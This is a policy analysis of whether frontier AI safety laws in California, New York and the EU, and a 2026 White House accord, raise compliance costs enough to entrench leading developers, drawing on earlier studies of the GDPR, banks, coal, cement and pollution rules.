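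Fixed compliance costs probably did not cause the sudden shift. Such costs would force small vendors to raise their prices or close, which takes longer than a week, and websites stopped using vendors that were still in business. The GDPR requires a website to choose vendors that offer sufficient guarantees that they will protect its visitors' data, and a website owner who can't check every vendor may prefer a well-known one. Small vendors can lose customers in this way even if compliance costs them nothing extra. This preference would also help explain the recovery, since websites could bring vendors back once they saw that regulators were issuing few large fines.

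### Did the GDPR drive out small apps?

Fixed costs are a more likely explanation for the decline in smartphone apps after the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

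If an app earns its developer $300 a year and complying with the GDPR costs $500, the developer may well withdraw it, while an app that earns $3 million will stay. The GDPR can also reduce the income that both large and small apps get from each user by restricting targeted advertising, so the fixed cost of compliance doesn't explain every app's exit.

The app study's main weakness is the lack of a good comparison group. Developers usually offer the same app in Europe and elsewhere, so the GDPR could affect apps everywhere. The study therefore has to compare the periods before and after May 2018, and its estimates of the law's effect could include the effects of other changes, such as Google's own removal of poor-quality apps.

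The fall in new apps probably matters more than the departures, because many old apps have hardly any users, while a few new ones become very popular. Nobody can tell in advance which ones will, so halving the number of new apps also removes some that would have become popular. Janssen and colleagues used a market model to estimate that the GDPR would reduce the value users get from apps by about a third in the long run. This estimate excludes the value of better privacy, and it assumes that the lower rate of entry is permanent, which data ending in 2019 cannot confirm. App entry might recover, as the number of website vendors did, although restoring a vendor to a website is much easier than creating an app that nobody built.

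Neither study measured whether the surviving companies became more profitable. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies around the world that were more and less exposed to the GDPR through their sales to Europe. Exposure reduced profits by about 8 per cent on average and sales by about 2 per cent. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The large companies therefore gained an advantage over their small rivals, but the study did not find that the law increased their profits.

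## What do frontier AI rules require, and what does compliance cost?

California, New York and the European Union have passed safety laws for developers of the most capable AI models, and six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The two state laws reserve their most expensive duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European law has no revenue test, so it can apply to much smaller companies. There are few good figures for what any of this costs, and the best-known estimates, from 2021, cover a different set of duties.

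### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest law of its kind in the country. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning someone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A startup that adapts another company's model is not a frontier developer unless it uses that much computing itself.

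SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers that already publish a "system card", the usual document describing a new model, can put the information there. All frontier developers must also tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

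A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, and protects its models from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It counts only if the model contributes to the incident by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or by escaping its developer's control.

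Large developers must review the framework every year and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model. They must also report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from using their models inside the company.

SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. The framework must describe the company's approach to outside assessment, but the company doesn't have to hire an assessor. An earlier draft required audits. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, that requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a cautious company has a reason to promise little in it.

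The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that never publishes its model report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The bill applied to models whose training took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced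 much of it with California's wording. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has the same two tiers and the same thresholds as SB 53. It differs in a few ways that affect cost:

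- Frontier developers have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe it happened.
- Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years, or pay $1,000 for each day it is missing.
- Large developers must share the running costs of the state office that administers the law.
- That office can add further reporting requirements without a new law.

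A developer can probably satisfy both states with one safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a third such law, which starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

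### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must generally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. There are exceptions for some open-source models.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

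A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. The code is stricter about outside scrutiny than the state laws are. Under the code, signatories should bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find anyone qualified.

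Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) points out that much of what developers disclose under the Act goes to regulators, whereas California's model reports are public. Regulators can ask follow-up questions, so the European documents may take more work, even where they cover the same tests.

The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. It is 30 per cent for a company with a turnover of €50 million, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

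### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 applies only to the companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

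The accord goes further than the state laws by requiring an auditor, but it sets no date by which the auditor must finish. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it also sets no penalty for missing a deadline. That could change, because the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

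The table compares the strictest tier of each scheme:

| | California | New York | EU | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same as California | Over 10^25 operations | Six signatories |
| Outside assessment | Describe approach | Describe approach | Usually expected under the code | Hire an auditor |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code | None announced |
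| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 2027 | In force | Voluntary |

### Which costs grow with the company?

Compliance costs are mostly fixed for the safety framework, a small compliance team, the anonymous reporting channel that California requires of large developers, and the board committee in the accord. These costs depend more on how many governments regulate a company than on its size, but the state laws are similar, which limits the extra work of complying with more than one.

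Companies pay for tests and a report for each model, so their costs rise with the number of models they release, though later tests are cheaper because companies can reuse earlier ones. Both state laws also require a new report for a "substantially modified" version of an old model, so frequent updates can be expensive.

The cost of monitoring grows with use, because more customers mean more conversations to check for misuse and more false alarms to investigate. Reporting incidents should cost little by comparison, because the state laws define them narrowly. For instance, the theft of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

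Security and auditing costs are harder to classify. Much of the cost of protecting a model from theft is the same for any company that a skilled attacker might target, but it rises with every extra data centre that holds a copy. Auditing is a cost per company if the auditor checks the company's procedures once a year, but a cost per model if the auditor tests every release. The announced deadlines for the accord don't specify which kind of audit signatories have to pay for.

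Unlike all of these, New York's charge for its state office depends on how many developers register. If the office costs $6 million a year and six developers pay equal shares, each pays $1 million. If three more register, each pays about $667,000. The law requires "pro rata" shares without specifying what they are proportional to, so the largest developers may pay more than the others, but each company's bill still falls when another registers.

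### What is known about the cost?

Standard tests can be cheap enough for even a very small developer to afford. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks, such as coding and using websites, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. That is less than $2 a run, or about $4,400 a model.

Tests for catastrophic risks need expert labour as well as computing. If ten specialists, each costing the company $300,000 a year, spend six weeks trying to get a new model to give dangerous help, their time costs about $346,000, nearly 80 times the cost of running the standard tests on one model. The salaries and the six weeks are assumptions, but labour would still be the larger cost if both were halved.

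Safeguards can cost far more than either kind of test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with weapons. They added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed for each answer. At that rate, a developer spending $10 million a year on answering customers would pay an extra $2.4 million, and one spending $1 billion an extra $237 million. The cost is the same share of spending for both, so size brings no advantage. Later versions of the filters needed much less computing. Neither state law requires filters, but a large developer that promises them in its framework has to run them.

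Some of this spending would have happened without the laws. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Their additional cost comes mainly from meeting the law's details and deadlines, while a company that reaches the threshold without a framework has to pay the full cost of compliance. Elliehausen drew the same distinction for banks, which would have done about half of their compliance work without any rules.

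### The dispute over the 2021 estimates

People who argue that AI regulation is expensive often cite figures from the early debate on the EU AI Act. High-risk systems under the Act are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or credit scoring. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Having the system checked would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to about 5 to 9 per cent of its value.

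A study by outside researchers for the Commission put the cost for the same system higher, at about €29,000, or 17 per cent. A company with no quality-management system, meaning a set of documented procedures for checking its own products, would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, used that study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. Mueller also warned that a small company could face costs of up to €400,000, which is roughly the study's highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology.

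Some of the study's researchers objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021) that 17 per cent was an upper limit for companies that did none of the required work already. They added that it applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority. They were right that a worst case for one kind of product is a poor guide to costs across the whole industry. But new companies are the most likely to have done none of the required work, so the higher figures are relevant to the cost of entry.

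Neither side's figures apply directly to frontier developers. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models only after the 2021 proposal, and a system worth €170,000 is very different from a model that costs $100 million to train.

### How heavy would the cost be for developers of different sizes?

If a compliance programme cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take up 2 per cent of a $1 billion development budget, 20 per cent of a $100 million budget, and all of a $20 million budget. The smallest developer would have to close or stay outside the law's scope.

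This assumes that the whole cost is fixed. Suppose instead that a developer pays $4 million for its framework and staff, $2 million for each model it releases, and 0.8 per cent of its budget for monitoring and other costs that grow with use. If the three developers release four models, two models and one model a year, the results are:

| Development budget | $1 billion | $100 million | $20 million |
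|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if all of it is fixed | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Share of budget | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| Cost if some of it grows with the company | $20 million | $8.8 million | $6.2 million |
| Share of budget | 2% | 8.8% | 31% |

The smallest developer's share is now about 15 times the largest one's, instead of 50 times. It is still a serious burden.

The $20 million compliance cost is an assumption. The nearest published figure for a company-wide compliance system is the disputed €400,000 from 2021. Treating euros and dollars as equal, that is 2 per cent of the smallest budget, 0.4 per cent of the middle one and 0.04 per cent of the largest. A frontier safety framework should cost more, because it needs scarce specialists and much better security. But the two figures differ by a factor of 50, so the same law could be a minor expense for a developer with a $20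 million budget or put it out of business, depending on which figure is closer to the actual cost.

In practice, the laws treat the three developers differently. To see which of them each law covers, suppose that each spends half its budget on training a single model, using chips that perform 10^15 useful operations a second and rent for $3 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $83 million, close to the $100 million in New York's original bill. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $8.3 million.

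| Development budget | $1 billion | $100 million | $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Basic duties in California and New York | Yes | No | No |
| Full duties in California and New York | If revenue exceeds $500 million | No | No |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| White House accord | If it signs | If it signs | If it signs |

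In this example, the state laws do not apply to either of the smaller developers. Even the largest has only the basic duties if it is still funded by investors and has little revenue. The full duties start at $500 million in revenue, so a $20 million programme would cost a developer at most 4 per cent of the revenue counted towards that threshold, whatever its development budget. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a small laboratory owned by a large company can have the full duties if it trains a big enough model.

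The EU's systemic-risk duties would apply to all three developers if they offered their models in the EU. The smallest would fall just under the threshold if the same chip cost $4 an hour, because the developer's $10 million would then buy only 9 × 10^24 operations.

Cheaper computing will bring smaller developers over these fixed thresholds. If the price fell by half, the $100 million developer could train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and would have the basic duties in California and New York. SB 53 allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also that their models might one day be dangerous enough to need a separate law.

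## Do the earlier findings carry over to frontier AI developers?

Only some of the earlier findings carry over. Much of the cost of complying with frontier AI rules is fixed, as it is for banks, but the American state laws leave out almost all small developers. Customers can also turn to foreign models, or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading developers are therefore unlikely to gain in absolute terms from the laws now in force. Requiring government approval before a model is released could restrict competition much more. No study appears to have measured how the laws in force have affected competition between frontier developers.

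In the earlier cases, five conditions made it more likely that large or established firms would gain:

| Condition | Earlier case | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the cost is fixed | Community banks | True, except for filters and monitoring |
| The rule binds smaller rivals | Coal mines after 1966 | Rarely in America, more often in the EU |
| Prices rise when rivals leave | Cement, but probably not cotton cloth | Closer to cotton cloth |
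| Newcomers have stricter duties | New plants under the Clean Air Act | No, unless governments start to require approval |
| The leaders already comply | Unionised factories | Mostly true |

### Is compliance or computing power the bigger barrier?

Small community banks spend a larger share of their overhead on compliance than mid-sized ones do. A small AI developer bound by the same duties as a large one would have a similar disadvantage, because a safety framework takes much the same work whatever the developer's size. This would not apply to a rule that made every developer devote a set share of its computing power to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses an Anthropic estimate that about 6 per cent of research computing went to safety, based on rough labels for a single week. Requiring 6 per cent from every developer would burden each in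 proportion to its computing power, but the White House accord sets no such share.

There is one official estimate of how much time a reporting duty would take frontier developers. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. According to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the department estimated this would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade associations called that far too low. The highest outside figure, $815,500 a year, came from the head of a company that makes cryptocurrency payment systems.

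At the chip prices assumed earlier, the smallest training run that the state laws cover costs about $83 million. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of an early draft of the California law, similarly puts it in the "high tens of millions of dollars" and calls that prohibitive for early-stage start-ups. The table compares several compliance costs with that run, taking $100 an hour for staff time and the $20 million programme assumed earlier:

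| | Cost a year | Share of an $83 million training run |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, official estimate | $33,300 | 0.04% |
| Reporting, highest estimate | $815,500 | 1% |
| Full compliance programme (assumed) | $20 million | 24% |

A developer also has to pay for experiments, staff and the computing that serves its customers. Computing power is a larger barrier than regulation. Goldman Sachs expected Chinese AI providers to invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), a paper from the think tank Funcas, argues that delaying the AI Act would not give Europe the scale or capital it lacks.

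A smaller barrier can still matter when added to a large one. Ryan attributed a sharp fall in new cement plants to a roughly 22 per cent rise in the cost of entry, and the assumed compliance programme would add a similar proportion to the cost of the training run. But cement companies had to pay before they could open, whereas an American AI developer has to pay for the full programme only after its revenue passes $500 million. In the EU, a developer may have to pay before it has any customers.

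The price of computing also protects incumbents from new competitors. Without that protection, an incumbent could not keep any gain from a rule. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that a company with its own cloud platform can reserve scarce processors and spread its fixed costs over many services. Leading developers would have these advantages without any safety law, but if a law pushed a rival out, they would make it harder for another company to take its place.

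### Which smaller rivals do the rules bind?

Small coal mines gained market share while Congress exempted them from federal safety rules, and their numbers fell quickly after it ended the exemption in 1966. The state AI laws similarly exempt small developers. California's SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, and New York's law also exempts academic research at universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). If these laws affect competition, they should help the small developers that don't have to comply.

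The EU's duties for systemic-risk models are closer to the coal rules after 1966, because they start at a tenth of the computing and have no revenue test. In Morningstar's *The EU AI Act is Coming into Force*, the fund manager David Winborne expects the Act to affect smaller European developers most. He reasons that companies such as Microsoft already have thorough controls, and that American firms could choose not to offer some products in Europe. His forecast covers the whole Act, which also regulates uses such as recruitment, but it fits the evidence from banks and coal.

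Exemptions can also change. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, uses the same computing threshold as the states but would let officials adjust it, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Officials could keep small developers exempt by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper. If they left it unchanged, more small developers would come under the law every year.

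### Would prices rise if a rival left?

Imports probably stopped American textile mills from charging more for cotton cloth, while shipping costs protected many cement makers from distant competitors. AI services are more like cloth, because a customer can use a model that runs on another continent. A developer in China or France can therefore sell to Americans without building anything in America.

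Open-weight models limit prices in a way that has no parallel in the earlier studies. A coal mine's output disappears when the mine closes, but if the developer of an open-weight model closes, anyone who has the model can go on running it and selling access to it. The owner of a closed model therefore can't charge more than the price of using the open one plus what the customer thinks the difference in quality is worth. If a customer can do a task for $3 on an open model and thinks the closed model's answer is worth $7 more, the closed model's owner can't charge more than $10, even if every other closed model disappears.

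This limit weakens as the old model falls behind newer ones, and it is weakest for the hardest tasks. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies, recommends using open models for most work and "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". A customer with such a problem may have only three or four developers to choose from, much as a builder may have only a few cement suppliers.

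Even a tiny rise in prices could give a leading developer an absolute gain. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A $20 million compliance programme is about 0.03 per cent of that, so a price rise of the same percentage would pay for it if sales held up. The tissue mills in Leone and Jackson's study needed a much larger increase. But the rule would have to cause the price rise, and a fixed cost does that only if it removes or deters a competitor. The state laws do not apply to most potential competitors.

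A ban on Chinese models could raise prices more than any of the safety laws. It would limit foreign competition, as a tariff on cement does, although American open-weight models would still compete. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* mentions reports in July 2026 that the Trump administration was reviving the idea.

### Do newcomers have stricter duties than incumbents?

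The Clean Air Act favoured existing plants because it set stricter standards for new ones. The state AI laws do the opposite, since their heaviest duties fall on companies with the most revenue. The EU gives models released before August 2025 two extra years to comply, which is a form of grandfathering. This extension is worth much less than an old plant's exemption, because a cement plant can run for decades while an AI model soon has better competitors.

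Under a disclosure law, a developer has to publish documents but can release its model when it likes. If the law instead required a licence or approval before release, the developer couldn't earn anything from the model until an official agreed. Becker and Henderson's interviewees said that negotiating permits for a major new plant could take two years.

If approval took six months, a newcomer that spent $10 million a month and had nothing else to sell would lose $60 million while it waited, three times the assumed cost of a compliance programme. An established developer would also have to wait, but it could keep selling its previous model. If only the most capable models needed approval, however, the leader would have to wait while less advanced competitors released theirs freely and caught up. Approval would therefore protect incumbents mainly if newcomers needed it too.

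Neither California nor New York requires approval. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and international rules, notes that in 2023 OpenAI argued publicly for licensing the most powerful models. In 2026 the White House briefly considered a review of models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. But the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI already had or signed agreements with a federal testing centre to evaluate their models before release.

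Compulsory audits are stricter than disclosure but much less restrictive than approval. According to CSIS, Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California and New York dropped it from their bills. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire government-licensed auditors to continually assess how they manage their risks. If few auditors qualified, they could charge high fees, but a start-up below the bill's threshold would not need to hire one.

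### Do the leaders already do what the rules require?

Leading AI developers already do much of what the new laws require. In this they resemble the unionised factories that Bartel and Thomas expected to gain from safety rules. CSIS found that modest bills reflecting industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes safety frameworks as an established best practice. It notes that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks.

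Safety rules also bound the unionised factories' non-union competitors, which had to catch up. Few of a leading AI developer's competitors have to do so under the state laws, because those the laws cover are mostly other leading developers with frameworks of their own, and those without frameworks are mostly exempt. The laws cost the leaders little and raise costs for few of their rivals, so they should not do much to help or hurt the leaders' competitive position.

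It could matter more to a company that grows past the threshold without a framework, since that company has to build everything at once. The leaders still have to spend money to comply, even with their existing practices, as American banks did with the 1991 law on savings accounts.

### Who could lose even if start-ups are exempt?

Developers just above a threshold would have the heaviest burden for their size. The assumed $20 million programme would take 3.9 per cent of revenue at a company with $510 million, while a company with $490 million would have only the basic duties. Trebbi and colleagues found a similar peak in compliance spending among mid-sized American firms. A developer might respond by training a smaller model, or by selling itself to a larger company that already has compliance staff, as some banks do. Such a sale would increase concentration without any developer failing.

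Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use models that run on other people's computers, or recall them, so they have to make them safe before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. They could not obey a rule that required monitoring or recall, however much they spent. Such a rule would resemble the 1969 coal law, which did not accept respirators as a substitute for reducing dust.

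California came close to such a rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which CSIS describes as one of its most controversial provisions. The governor vetoed the bill, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the requirement. SB 53 lets developers describe their own safeguards, so an open-weight developer can choose ones that suit it.

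Companies that modify other developers' models could also lose if legislators widened the definition of a frontier developer. Such a company is unlikely to reach the state laws' threshold by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits, uses a broader definition, which includes companies that significantly extend a model's abilities through further training or new features such as tools. A company can do that cheaply. If it spends $2 million on further training, a reporting duty that costs $815,500 a year would add 41 per cent to its training cost, compared with 1 per cent for a developer that spends $83 million training a model from scratch.

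### The argument that safety rules entrench the leaders

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry turning regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was "damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

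Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns a stake in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". These replies concern the company's motives. A rule can help or ruin a company's competitors whatever the company's motives for supporting it, so neither side's view of Anthropic is much evidence of the effects.

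The better reply is that the state laws exempt start-ups, so Sacks's accusation is weak as a claim about the direct effect of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Start-ups could still lose indirectly if the developers whose models they use passed on their costs, but $20 million is too little to noticeably affect prices at a company with billions in revenue.

Sacks made a stronger argument in August 2026, when he warned that a regulatory agency would become a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He said models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and the United States would fall behind China. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants more heavily than AI companies and still has over 3,000 restaurants, although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. Cement is a better comparison than restaurants, which almost anyone with some savings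 can open, and stricter permits in the cement industry were associated with fewer new plants. Sacks's warning is plausible if approval is compulsory, but no such requirement is in force in America.

Sacks was responding to a post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier developers while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Amodei pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training, and for less capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing. His account of the exemptions describes the thresholds in the state laws well, but it doesn't address the concern about companies just above them.

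Amodei's post was a reply to the investor Gavin Baker, who had made the broader charge that Anthropic wanted only itself and the government to decide who could use very powerful AI. Baker based this partly on a remark that others attributed to Amodei, but Anthropic denied that Amodei had said it. The evidence on compliance costs cannot settle Baker's concern, which is about control over access.

#### Slowing the frontier

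Critics raised another form of the argument in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that the company making the proposal was winning the race. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) accepted that the proposal might be sincere, but argued that a slower pace would be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) warned that government-backed pacing could make a few companies indispensable to writing the rules that restrain them.

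Supporters reply that no company can safely slow down alone. Employees of frontier developers organised a letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, warning that competition could soon make coordinated restraint impossible. This safety argument can be right even if slowing down also makes the leading companies richer.

The critics have some support in economic theory. An agreed slowdown could work like the cartel-like rules that Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz described, letting the leading developers spend less on training and earn money for longer from their existing models. The leaders would benefit only if the slowdown also bound the developers trailing them. Otherwise, smaller and foreign developers would catch up, and the leaders would lose the advantage that lets them charge more.

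#### Restrictions on open models

The open-weights letter argued that "premature restrictions" on open models would stifle competition and drive innovation overseas, and warned against leaving critical technology with a few providers. Many of its signatories had a commercial interest in open models. None of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. But Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed within days, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported, though Anthropic had not.

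Amodei wrote in August that the rules should leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. He added that open models only partly solve the problem of concentration, because running them also takes computing power. Both points are fair, but so is the letter's warning about prices. If open models hold down what closed developers can charge, restricting them is one of the likelier ways an AI safety rule could produce an absolute gain for the leading developers. The state laws do not prohibit open models.

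#### What scholars and legislators say

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that compliance costs "can paradoxically reinforce concentration", but doesn't measure whether they do. It also discusses how the cost of switching suppliers locks in customers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, responds to the related objection that rules for frontier developers would hold back economic growth. It argues that competition may leave most of AI's value with the people who use it, so growth depends more on wide adoption than on making it easier to develop advanced models. This argument assumes that competition will continue, which the critics doubt.

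The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they aimed it at the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor.

Anthropic's lobbying fits poorly with the idea that it expects strict rules to protect it. In October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that the company had drafted. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the draft left out some things the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*), and the company promised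 to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Large coal operators also supported federal safety law while opposing the parts that would cost them most. The lobbying does not show whether the companies benefited in either case.

### What has happened since the laws took effect?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. No one appears to have studied how share prices responded to either law or to the EU's duties for frontier developers. No one seems to have systematically counted market exits or delayed releases either.

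The closest study is *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund. It examined share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. Companies with both a larger EU presence and faster hiring for AI had higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for companies with compliance experience, and differences in size, foreign exposure or lobbying did not explain it. The study's interpretation is that investors valued experience of EU regulation.

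This supports the idea that a rule favours companies prepared for it, as Bartel and Thomas expected of unionised factories. It shows only a relative advantage, and it can't show what investors think of the duties for frontier models, because legislators added those later. As with the 1972 water-pollution law, the details that would decide who paid most did not yet exist.

The clearest case of a government restricting a frontier model in 2026 hurt a leading developer. On 12 June the federal government issued an export order that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. The restriction was temporary and did not come from any of the safety laws, but it shows that an incumbent can lose customers when the government limits who may use its models, while its competitors keep selling.

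Customers can lose as well. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a study of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. The study found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent during the ban. The ban was much harsher than a reporting duty, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of transparency laws.

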